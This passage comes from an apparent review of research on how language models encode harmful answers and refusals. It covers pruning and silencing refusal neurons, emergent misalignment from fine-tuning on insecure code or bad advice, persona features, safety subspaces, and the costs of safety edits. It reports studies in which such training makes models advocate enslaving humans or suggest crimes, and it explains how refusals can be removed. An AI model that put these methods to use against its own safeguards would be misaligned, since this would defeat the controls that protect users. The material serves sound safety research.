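The study's title changed as its evidence grew. The version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, was titled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism*. The version for ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, added "Distinct" before "Unified". The latest version replaces "Content" with "Responses" and drops "Unified".

Both changes fit the evidence better. The experiments measured answers to harmful requests, but a model can also produce harmful text without being asked. As for "unified", the earlier abstracts attributed emergent misalignment to the same mechanism. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on one narrow kind of bad advice makes a model misbehave more generally. In the latest version, removing the weights for harmful answers only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment, and the researchers treat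 the two as distinct.

An earlier text described harmfulness as a "structured, localized, and causally accessible mechanism". "Causally accessible" still seems right, since removing the weights has a large and specific effect. But "localized" now needs qualification, because the later search through the layers found no small region that accounts for the effect. The researchers present pruning as a way to study models, not a safety measure ready for use.

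### Removing neurons that refusals depend on

Other researchers have looked for the neurons behind refusals, in a sense the opposite target. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, studied ten models that accept images as well as text. They first picked out neurons whose activity differed between harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. Then they tested each neuron by replacing its activation with its average on harmless requests. This is gentler than setting the activation to zero, because it simulates how active the neuron would have been if the request had looked safe.

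After silencing the neurons they had found, Li and colleagues repeated the search to look for backups. In one Qwen model, successive rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across the ten models, the first round found only 38 to 78 percent of the neurons eventually found. Some of the neurons found later may have narrowly missed the cutoff in the first round rather than being true backups. The search stopped after three rounds, and in the largest Gemma model the third round found 30 neurons, one more than the second, so there were probably more to find.

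For text, the search ended with 48 to 130 neurons per model, out of about a million candidates. Silencing them reduced refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests like those used in the search and by 2 to 21 points on a different set of requests. Other abilities changed little. These neuron counts can't be compared directly with the number of weights that Orgad and colleagues removed, because a single neuron in a model of this size uses thousands of weights.

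For harmful images, the same method found between zero and nine neurons per model. Silencing them often reduced refusals on images similar to those used in the search, but the effect mostly disappeared on new images. Further tests suggested that refusals of harmful images depend on patterns spread across many neurons. A model can therefore have a concentrated mechanism for refusing harmful text but not for refusing harmful images.

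Li and colleagues caution that a neuron may control either the decision to refuse or only the usual wording of a refusal. In some of their models, silencing the neurons mostly removed stock phrases. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, found an example of this in Qwen3-4B, a text model. They removed 50 of its 350,208 neurons and gave it 520 harmful requests. The form of the response changed in 80 percent of cases, most often from a standard refusal to a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. Only three answers complied, all with disclaimers. Counting apologies would have wrongly suggested that the model had lost most of its safety training.

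The same study tested necessity and sufficiency separately. It measured how strongly the model preferred a first word typical of refusals to one typical of compliance. Removing the 50 neurons reduced this preference by 64 percent, while removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2 percent. When the researchers set the neurons to their activations on harmful requests, the model refused all six harmless requests tested. The neurons are sufficient in the weaker sense, because they can trigger an unwarranted refusal but need the rest of the network to write it.

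The results depend heavily on how researchers classify the answers. In a smaller test with short answers, Liu, Li and Wu counted 12 of 14 refusals as turning into compliance after the same removal, compared with three compliant answers among the 520 in the larger test. They may have counted some answers as compliance in the smaller test that they classified as warnings in the larger one. Removing the neurons even made 7 of 17 answers about suicide more cautious, changing them from an unclear response to a refusal.

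They also searched for neurons behind seven other behaviors in the same model. Removing the neurons affected only one of these, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken claim. For the other six, including arithmetic, factual recall and the choice between English and Chinese, the search found high-scoring neurons, but removing them changed nothing. The scores partly reflected how strongly a neuron responded to a change in the prompt, and a neuron can respond strongly without the behavior depending on it.

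A result for one family of models does not necessarily hold for another. Removing the 50 highest-ranked neurons weakened the preference for refusing by 61 percent in one comparison with Qwen3-4B, and by 39 percent in both a small Llama model and a Gemma 3 model. It had no effect in Gemma 2 9B.

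## Fine-tuning experiments: narrow changes with broad effects

Fine-tuning shows which behaviors change together when training can adjust any weight, whereas removing part of a network shows which behaviors depend on that part. Fine-tuning is more like breeding animals for one trait than disabling a gene, and such breeding often changes other traits too. The most striking case in language models is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to misbehave on a narrow task also misbehaves on unrelated subjects.

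### Insecure code and its side effects

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and several later ones. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment or warning. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new requests of the same kind. But when people asked it ordinary questions, it sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave violent or illegal advice, or praised Nazi ideology.

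The researchers measured this with eight open-ended questions, one of which asked what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the answers for harm and filtered out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time and the original never did. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. These questions give a model unusual freedom to misbehave, so the rates are weak evidence of how it would behave in everyday use.

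Three comparisons narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause it. Training on the same insecure code didn't have it either when the user in the examples had asked for such code, for instance to teach a class. A model can therefore learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned, and Betley and colleagues suspect that the cause is the intent the examples imply. Third, a model trained to comply with harmful requests did so but showed no similar misbehavior elsewhere, while the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. Compliance and broad misbehavior are evidently different traits, since training can increase either without the other.

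Training examples can cause broad misalignment without containing advice or code. Another experiment used number sequences that a model had generated under instructions to be evil, and left those instructions out of the training data. The sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911. Models trained on them also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the format of the question resembled the training examples. Numbers from a model without those instructions had almost no effect. Models trained on insecure code likewise misbehaved more when they had to answer in the form of Python code. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* also reports that misbehavior appears more readily when the test prompts share the structure of the training prompts. The effect is broad but uneven, so a test whose format differs from the training data could miss much of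 it.

Stopping the training early doesn't look like a solution. Betley and colleagues tested a Qwen coding model every ten training steps. By about step 40, its skill at the narrow task had begun to diverge from that of a model trained on secure code, and its answers to the other questions began to diverge later. The narrow skill was still improving at that point, so the model never fully learned the task before its other answers started to change.

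### Personas as an explanation

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misbehavior than obviously wrong advice.

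To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a dictionary of 2.1 million learned features, like those described in the section on inspection. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning and tested whether adding each one to the original model made it misbehave. The feature that most effectively caused misbehavior, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misbehavior. Several of the other strong features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

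Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, because that makes the training answers more probable. These characters also behave badly in other ways, and the model takes on that behavior too.

A simple calculation shows why training might take this route. Suppose a model has two adjustable quantities. One, *a*, makes it write like a reckless person on every subject, and the other, *b*, affects only financial advice. The score of a bad financial answer is

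score = 3a + b

Both start at zero. Gradient steps change *a* three times as fast as *b*, so when the score reaches 10, *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, and *a*, the general quantity, accounts for nine-tenths of the improvement. The total distance moved is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, whereas reaching the same score with *b* alone would take a distance of 10. Nothing in the financial examples penalizes the effect of *a* on other subjects. If the user had asked for bad advice as a classroom example, a helpful teacher would also give it, so there would be less reason for *a* to change.

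The proposal depends on the characters existing before fine-tuning, and there is decent evidence that they do. Betley and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a model that had only been pretrained, although its answers were harder to judge because they all came as code. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62 percent of cases. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

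The broad effects involve more than one character, though. In GPT-4o, strengthening the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, while strengthening a feature for satire produced factual errors. Each fine-tuning dataset led to a different mixture of bad behaviors, and no mixture matched the effect of strengthening any single feature.

Some of the misbehavior may also occur because any further training can weaken what a model learned in alignment training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions posted on a website. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but so did the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. Bad intent can hardly explain the effect of good chemistry answers. Weakened alignment training can't be the full explanation either, because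 it wouldn't explain misbehavior in a model that had never had alignment training.

### Shared directions and shared components

If different narrow tasks strengthen the same characters, they should change the model's internal activity in similar ways. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues looked for such similarities in models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. They found similar directions associated with misalignment in separately trained models, and could use a direction from one model to suppress misbehavior in another, according to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026). Wang and colleagues report that Turner's team could produce broad misbehavior by training a very small addition to a single table of weights. The change that causes it can therefore be quite simple.

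Similar activity could still come from different components. Haseeb and Tahir tested this in three fine-tuned copies of a Qwen model with three billion weights. They looked at attention heads, the units that make up the attention component. Out of 368 heads, they chose the five in each copy that contributed most to its misalignment direction. Three heads were on all three lists, which would almost never happen by chance. They then replaced the output of each copy's five heads with what the original model's heads would have produced:

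| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | With the five chosen heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed as coherent as before. The heads clearly matter, but the test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, and more than half of the misalignment remained in the medical copy. The researchers also moved the output of the three shared heads from one copy to another. This restored 59 to 119 percent of the heads' original effect on the copy's preference for misaligned answers, so the heads seem to do much the same thing in all three copies.

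### Learning the narrow task alone

A model that gave bad financial advice but otherwise behaved well would show that training can separate this narrow fault from broader bad behavior. Zhang and colleagues report, citing later work by Soligo's team, that models can learn such a narrow solution but that the general one is more efficient and more stable. This is what we would expect from the calculation with *a* and *b*.

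Zhang and colleagues then asked whether ordinary training could sometimes reach the narrow solution with a different schedule for the size of its steps. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* covers 29 schedules, all for one Qwen model and one dataset of risky financial advice. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice at least as well as another model did and also behaved noticeably better elsewhere. In most of their experiments, the better a model learned the narrow data, the more it misbehaved. This result is not very surprising, because changing the schedule doesn't change what the training data reward. It leaves open whether different data or an added penalty would lead to the narrow solution.

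Orgad and colleagues found that removing certain weights *before* fine-tuning does change the outcome. They used the pruning method described in the previous section to find weights that supported narrow bad advice, based on answers from a model already fine-tuned to give it. They then removed these weights from a model that had not yet been fine-tuned this way, and trained it on the bad advice. They used the same three models as before and the same three subjects as Turner's team, and counted only misaligned answers unrelated to the subject of the training.

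The pruned models misbehaved much less in every case, but they still learned to give the bad advice. Removing random weights made no difference to the misbehavior. On a scale from 0 to 10 for how strongly an answer showed the narrow behavior, models without fine-tuning scored at most 0.54. Fine-tuned models scored far higher, and about equally high with and without pruning, even on the prompts that the researchers had used to choose the weights. In most cases, removing the weights chosen for one subject also reduced the misbehavior caused by training on another. Removing the weights chosen with extreme sports made one Qwen model significantly worse at coding.

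A model can still learn to give bad advice after the weights chosen for their connection with bad advice are removed. The calculation suggests an explanation. If *a* can't change, training has to reach the score of 10 through *b*, and the model learns the financial advice without becoming reckless on other subjects. If this explanation is right, pruned models will also need larger changes to their remaining weights, which should be easy to check.

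### Direct or mediated pleiotropy

The bad advice is unlikely to cause the rest of the misbehavior. The model praises a dictator without first giving financial advice, and the classroom comparison shows that insecure code can occur without broad misalignment. As with phenylketonuria, the type of pleiotropy depends on what counts as a trait. If only outward behaviors count, the persona changes are a case of direct pleiotropy, because they affect both behaviors and neither behavior causes the other. If the persona also counts, the pleiotropy is mediated.

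The mediated description is more useful for preventing the side effect, because it implies that holding the persona fixed should stop the spread. Betley and colleagues cite two studies in which suppressing persona features substantially reduced misalignment. Attempts at repair provide more evidence. Wang and colleagues gave the model they had trained on insecure code 35 short steps of further training. Training on either correct code or correct health advice removed nearly all of its broad misbehavior, with only 0.5 percent left after the health advice. But by the end of a longer run, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on correct code. The health advice seems to have mainly weakened the persona and left more of the narrow habit in place.

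The speed of such repairs may be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found at first that a few good examples could undo the damage, but this was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the answers were of similar length, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. The study concludes that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied and that the evidence for a stable internal signature is limited. This is a reason to be cautious about the persona account, although differences in answer length wouldn't explain why the same feature can both cause and suppress misbehavior.

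Some of the pleiotropy could also be spurious, because fine-tuning usually changes many weights at once and different ones might cause the narrow and the broad behavior. The pruning result is compatible with this, since pruning prevented one behavior and left the other. But if the two sets of weights were unrelated, it would be strange for training on bad medical advice, insecure code and sinister numbers to all change the weights behind the broad behavior. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* that even training a model to stop refusing requests in one subject can cause broad misalignment. A shared cause seems more likely, though no experiment has yet traced it all the way from the changed weights to the answers.

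### Looking for a safety subspace

Emergent misalignment links harmful behaviors with one another. A separate question is whether the changes that make a model safe or unsafe can be distinguished from those that make it useful. Several methods for protecting models during fine-tuning assume that they can. These methods assume that alignment training moves the weights in certain directions, which form a "safety subspace", and try to keep later training from interfering with it.

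Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this in five models from the Llama and Qwen families, with between one and seven billion weights. They started with the alignment update, meaning the difference between the weights after and before alignment training:

Δ = W(aligned) − W(base)

For each table of weights, a standard method called singular value decomposition splits this difference into simple pieces, ordered by size. Each piece has a direction in the layer's output, and the directions of the largest pieces are the main directions of alignment training. If safety has its own subspace, those directions are an obvious place to look for it.

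The researchers then fine-tuned the aligned models on either 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful answers. They split each update into the part that lay along the main directions of alignment training and the part at right angles to them. Neither update was concentrated in the main directions, but in both cases changes along those directions had more effect than changes of equal size along random ones. In the smallest Llama model, keeping only the part of the update in the top quarter of directions preserved 35 percent of the gain in math and 39 percent of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 17 and 20 percent for a random quarter. The model therefore seems to be sensitive to changes along the main directions of alignment training, whatever it is learning.

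### When usefulness and harmfulness fall together

In a more realistic test, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a dataset of 80 percent math problems and 20 percent harmful examples. They tried to preserve the model's math skill while removing the harmfulness by taking out the part of the fine-tuning update along the main alignment directions. As they took out more of it, math skill and harmfulness both declined.

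The table gives results for three of the models when the researchers used half of the directions. Each cell shows accuracy in math and then harmfulness, which another model rated from 1 to 5:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Full update | Half, by alignment directions | Half, by random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20%, 1.74 | 30%, 3.08 | 25%, 2.15 | 25%, 2.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61%, 1.47 | 73%, 1.99 | 65%, 1.69 | 64%, 1.57 |
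| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74%, 1.30 | 81%, 1.96 | 75%, 1.60 | 75%, 1.48 |

The trade-off between math gains and harmfulness is not exactly proportional. Llama kept half of its math gain but only 31 percent of the added harmfulness. Random directions gave the same result, so the benefit came from making the update smaller rather than from finding its harmful part. The larger Qwen model lost most of its math gain and kept almost half of the added harmfulness.

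Safety might still have a subspace somewhere else, so the researchers also compared the updates directly. For each update they took the fewest main directions that accounted for a given share of its squared size. If Q₁ and Q₂ are tables listing these directions for two updates, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions, the overlap is

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The numerator is the sum of the squared cosines between every direction in the first set and every direction in the second. The result is 1 if the smaller set lies within the larger and 0 if the two sets are at right angles. If each update has two main directions, and the updates share one while the others are at right angles, the overlap is 1/2. Two random sets of 400 directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions have an average overlap of 0.1.

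Alignment training and harmful training push a model's safety in opposite ways. If safety had its own subspace, these two updates should overlap strongly, because the measure ignores whether a change goes forward or backward along a direction. All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but the overlap between alignment and harmful training was never the largest. In the aligned models, math and harmful training overlapped most. Both of those updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, which could make them alike for reasons unrelated to their content. But that doesn't explain why, in the models the researchers safety-trained themselves, the safety update overlapped most with math.

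They found the same pattern when they safety-trained one small model with direct preference optimization, and when they filtered one layer at a time in another. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed stable and the models still rarely refused harmless requests, so the results don't come from damage to the models or from excessive caution.

### How the pruning result can also be true

Orgad and colleagues removed harmful answers with little loss of most other abilities, while Ponkshe and colleagues could not remove harmfulness without also losing usefulness. The two results are compatible because the studies changed different things. Orgad and colleagues used pruning, which can remove one weight without changing those around it, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues changed the main directions of alignment training, each of which involves a whole table of weights.

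Suppose that harmful examples raise one weight by 1 and math problems raise another by 1, so training on a mixture raises both. Suppose also that alignment training had earlier moved both weights by the same amount. Removing the part of the new update along that direction removes the whole update, including the math. Resetting only the first weight removes the harm and keeps the math. The two functions are perfectly separable in this example, but not along the direction of alignment training.

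Ranking an update's directions by size could also hide a small set of important weights. Orgad and colleagues removed at most 0.001 percent of a model's weights. If an update changed all weights by similar amounts, the weights they removed would account for at most about 0.001 percent of its squared size, too little to influence the main directions.

Ponkshe and colleagues write that they found no evidence of *any* linear subspace specific to safety. However, all possible changes to a chosen set of weights also form a linear subspace, and they didn't test subspaces of that kind. Their results are strong evidence that the directions existing protection methods use aren't specific to safety, and weaker evidence against separability in general. They say their findings are compatible with a single direction controlling refusals in a given model, but they dispute that such a direction affects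 only safety and stays the same through further training.

The studies also tested different behaviors. Ponkshe and colleagues made harmful requests directly, so a model could score well by refusing. Orgad and colleagues tested whether models could still produce harmful answers once refusals were bypassed. A model's tendency to refuse could be entangled with its general abilities even if its ability to write harmful answers is not. This probably explains only part of the disagreement, because pruning could also remove refusals while leaving much of the model's general ability intact.

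Model size may also explain some of the disagreement. Among the Qwen models, pruning gave a clean separation only in models larger than any Ponkshe and colleagues studied. At the sizes both teams tested, their results disagree much less.

The tests also differed, because pruning removes an ability from a finished model, whereas the mixed dataset tests whether a model can learn one thing without learning another. Further training restored much of the pruned models' harmfulness, so a pruned model fine-tuned on the mixture of math and harmful answers would probably learn both, even if pruning had separated them cleanly.

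## Side effects measured after safety edits

Developers can adjust the strength of nearly every safety edit, for example by deleting more weights or training for longer. To measure a trade-off, researchers apply the edit at several strengths, test both harmful and useful behavior each time, and plot one against the other. That edit can separate the two if harmful behavior falls a lot before useful behavior starts to fall.

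### Reading a trade-off curve

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested an edit called steering, which changes a model's activity while it writes and leaves the weights alone. They used Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, and a dictionary of 24,576 learned features for its sixth layer. One of these features was active when the model refused a dangerous request. The researchers held it at a fixed high value and concentrated on two strengths, 10 and 12. For comparison, they also tried adding an instruction about safety to the prompt:

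| Setting | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | General knowledge | School math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58% | 6% | 69% | 83% |
| Steering, strength 10 | 91% | 41% | 59% | 70% |
| Steering, strength 12 | 96% | 68% | 36% | 36% |
| Safety instruction | 70% | 18% | 68% | 84% |

At strength 10, refusals of unsafe requests rose by 32 percentage points and the general-knowledge score fell by 10. Raising the strength to 12 increased refusals by only another 5 points and lowered the general-knowledge score by another 23. Testing only strength 10 would not have shown how close the model was to this steep decline. Guessing scores 25 percent on the four-option general-knowledge questions, and at strength 12 the model had lost three-quarters of its lead over guessing.

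Random refusal is a useful baseline for such a curve. A system that refuses half of all requests at random halves both its harmful and its useful answers, and building it requires no understanding of the network. An edit is only interesting if it does better. At strength 10, the steered model answered 78 percent fewer unsafe requests and 37 percent fewer safe ones. With random refusals, answering 78 percent fewer unsafe requests would have meant answering 78 percent fewer safe ones too.

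The comparison with the safety instruction is harder to judge because the instruction barely affected the general tests but also prevented fewer unsafe answers. A fair comparison would use a weaker steering setting that made the model refuse 70 percent of unsafe requests, as the instruction did.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, ranked the neurons of two models that describe images and switched them off in order of importance. LLaVA-1.5, which has seven billion weights, stopped producing meaningful text once four or five neurons were off. InstructBLIP, a model of similar size, lasted until between 1,200 and 10,600 were off, depending on what the pictures showed. In both models the text first got somewhat worse and then collapsed suddenly. A test with a single number of neurons switched off, just short of the collapse,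 would show only the mild decline. A collapsed model also gives no harmful answers, so it would get a perfect score on a test that measured only harmfulness.

### What an average can hide

Even a complete curve shows only the costs that somebody chose to measure. *SAVeR²* (2026), which is about safety training for models that reason at length before answering, defines the cost as the change in a model's reasoning score J:

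Δ = J(after safety training) − J(before)

By this definition, an edit has no side effect if Δ is zero or positive, even if the model got worse in a way the reasoning test doesn't cover. For example, the pruned Llama model began refusing harmless financial questions.

Average loss has a similar weakness, and Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, worked out how bad it can be. Suppose a program checks everything a model writes, rejects some of it and makes the model try again. If the program accepts every possible document with a probability of at least ε, then for a document of n tokens

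rise in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

If a biased program filtered a language model's output and accepted only one in a hundred documents about women, each such document would become at most 100 times less probable. Its total loss would therefore rise by at most ln 100, or about 4.6, which is less than 0.01 per token for a 500-token document. The filtered system would almost never write about women, yet its average loss would barely change. A small rise in loss is therefore poor evidence that an edit did no damage, although a large rise is good evidence that it did.

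### Detoxification and dialect

Two teams documented in 2021 that early attempts to make language models less toxic had a side effect of this kind. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to GPT-2 medium, including fine-tuning on harmless comments and steering with a toxicity classifier, and then measured how well the models predicted non-toxic tweets.

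One steering method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in White-Aligned English (the researchers' term for English closer to that of white Americans) and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". These are increases in loss of about 0.7 and 1.5. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. At the strongest setting of another method, it was almost 400 times as high. People who compared the models' writing also noticed the difference, and all the detoxified models tended to change the subject when a prompt was in African-American English.

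Welbl and colleagues instead filtered the training text. They trained models with 1.4 billion weights on web documents after removing those that an automatic classifier scored as likely to be toxic. The strictest filter left 22 percent of the documents. It raised the loss by 0.17 on the test documents least likely to be toxic and by 0.9 on those most likely to be. Filtering also created new disparities between groups and widened existing ones. The unfiltered model had predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for the women. Among the ethnic groups in the test, text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, and its loss increased the most.

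Xu and colleagues attribute these side effects to the labels used to train toxicity classifiers. People who rate comments often don't know African-American English and mistake it for abuse, and real abuse often targets minorities, so words for those groups appear in many toxic comments. A classifier trained on such ratings learns to treat both the dialect and the words for minorities as signs of toxicity. Welbl and colleagues found evidence of this in their most strictly filtered model, where 30 percent of the generated texts that the classifier still flagged contained the word "gay". When strongly detoxified models produced texts with high toxicity scores, human raters considered most of them harmless.

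If the labels caused this side effect, it is spurious pleiotropy, and better labels should remove most of it. But neither team repeated its experiment with corrected labels. Welbl and colleagues also didn't report a model trained on a *random* 22 percent of the documents. African-American English made up only 0.07 percent of their documents to begin with, and any large cut in training text might hurt performance on a rare dialect more than on a common one.

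Filtering has another side effect that would probably remain even with perfect labels. A toxicity detector built on the filtered model's internal activity was slightly worse than one built on the original's, scoring 0.73 instead of 0.78 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. This is presumably because reading insults teaches a model to recognize them as well as write them.

### Changing one fact at a time

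Researchers have also edited weights to correct individual facts, such as who is president, which are much narrower targets than toxicity. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied four editing methods to three models and tested them on eight general tasks, including reasoning, summarizing and judging whether a film review is favorable. With a method called ROME, scores fluctuated and tended to fall as edits accumulated. With another method, a single edit changed less than 1 percent of the weights in a seven-billion-weight model but brought its scores close to zero on all eight tasks.

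Gu and colleagues think the edits change the weights too much and overfit the new facts. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 20 percent of the weights in the edited table had changed by more than 7.7 percent of their original value. After 15 edits, 73 percent had, and the total change was about seven times as large as after one edit. If the damage grows with the square of the total change, as the curvature formula implies for edits in a fixed direction, 15 edits could do almost 50 times as much damage as one. The measurements are as consistent with this explanation as they are with overfitting.

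To reduce the damage, they kept only the 40 percent of changes that were largest relative to the original weights and canceled the rest. The models retained more than 94 percent of the editing performance and did better on most of the general tasks, though they still had trouble judging sentiment. Much of the original damage therefore came from changes that contributed little to storing the new facts.

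Factual edits can affect safety too. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) cites earlier evidence that such edits make models give more harmful answers. In its own tests on older Llama and Mistral models, the effect varied with the subject and the layer edited.

### Where a behavior is and where to change it

A natural way to avoid side effects is to find where a model stores something and edit only there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts learned by GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. They located each fact by causal tracing. For example, a model given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of" assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.92. When the researchers added random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.001. They then restored the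 original activity in a few layers at a time and measured how much of the probability came back. By this measure, the layers that restored a lot of it carry the fact.

Next they used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, at nine different layers. If location mattered, edits should have worked best at the layers that carried the fact. In the sixth layer, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent. Tracing was hardly more useful when the goal was to erase a fact, and it didn't predict which edits would leave similar facts unchanged.

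Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up from layer to layer, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to store it. Their tests covered only simple facts and fairly coarse locations, so other ways of locating a behavior might still help in editing it.

A newer experiment on safety has a similar result. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, studied three models that accept images. They looked for neurons that contribute strongly on harmful requests and not on harmless ones. In a Qwen model they then either switched these neurons off or gave the model safety training that could change only them. The table shows how often the model gave unsafe answers, averaged over ten languages:

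| Edit | Harm mainly in the image | Harm mainly in the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 19.6% |
| Switch off the chosen neurons | 51.2% | 58.4% |
| Switch off random neurons | 26.1% | 20.7% |
| Train only the chosen neurons | 6.2% | 5.5% |
| Train only random neurons | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA | 7.2% | 6.9% |

The upper half of the table is good evidence that the model's refusals depend on the chosen neurons. But training random neurons achieved 94 percent of the improvement on images and 87 percent on text, so the results don't support Shi and colleagues' claim that the chosen neurons are "irreplaceable" targets for training. A model can rely on certain neurons for a behavior and still learn more of that behavior when almost any other neurons are trained.

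The side effects are the better argument for the method. In the LLaVA model, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score on questions about images from 47 to 30, whereas training only the chosen neurons raised it to 51. In the Llama model, the score fell from 55 to 47 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 54 with the chosen neurons. Neither kind of training damaged Qwen. Refusals of harmless requests hardly increased. However, the comparison lacks a general-ability score for models in which random neurons were trained. The targeted training changed only 0.03 percent of the weights, compared with 0.11 percent for ordinary fine-tuning, so the smaller edit may have protected the models regardless of which neurons were trained.

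### The safety tax on reasoning models

By 2025, many developers were training models to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, which made them better at hard problems but often less safe. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the side effects of restoring safety. They fine-tuned a reasoning model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. They tested two sets of responses, one containing long reasoning and the other repeating the same short thought before each refusal.

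| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With safety training, long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With safety training, short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on the short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable with this order of training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an effect that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably" cause.

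The two safety-trained models aren't points on a single curve, however, because they learned from different kinds of examples. In another model, LIMO, training on the long responses lowered accuracy on a science test from 49 to 41 percent, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. LIMO became no safer, so at least some of the loss in reasoning ability can't be explained by a gain in safety.

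Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected instead that safety examples harm reasoning because other models or people wrote them, in a style foreign to the model being trained. So they had a seven-billion-weight reasoning model restate each example in its own words, and trained it on those versions. Its average reasoning score fell from 57.8 to 48.7 percent, compared with a fall to 18.5 percent when it was trained on the original short refusals. The share of safe answers rose from 38 percent to 96 percent with the restated examples and to 99.5 percent with the originals.

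Most of this model's drop in score therefore came from how the examples were written. But restating a stock phrase also makes it more varied and perhaps longer, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a familiar style from the effect of more variety. Restating another set of examples, which already contained careful reasoning, helped much less. It raised the score from 40.7 to 44.1 percent, so something else must account for the rest of the loss from those examples.

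Xie and colleagues found no tax in one run, which trained the same model on the restated refusals with a light form of LoRA. Afterward, 98.7 percent of the model's answers were safe, and its reasoning score was 59.2 percent, slightly above the starting point. This is a counterexample to the claim that the tax is inevitable, at least on these tests. The experiment is worth repeating because the comparison run with the original refusals left the model almost unchanged, as if the training had not worked.

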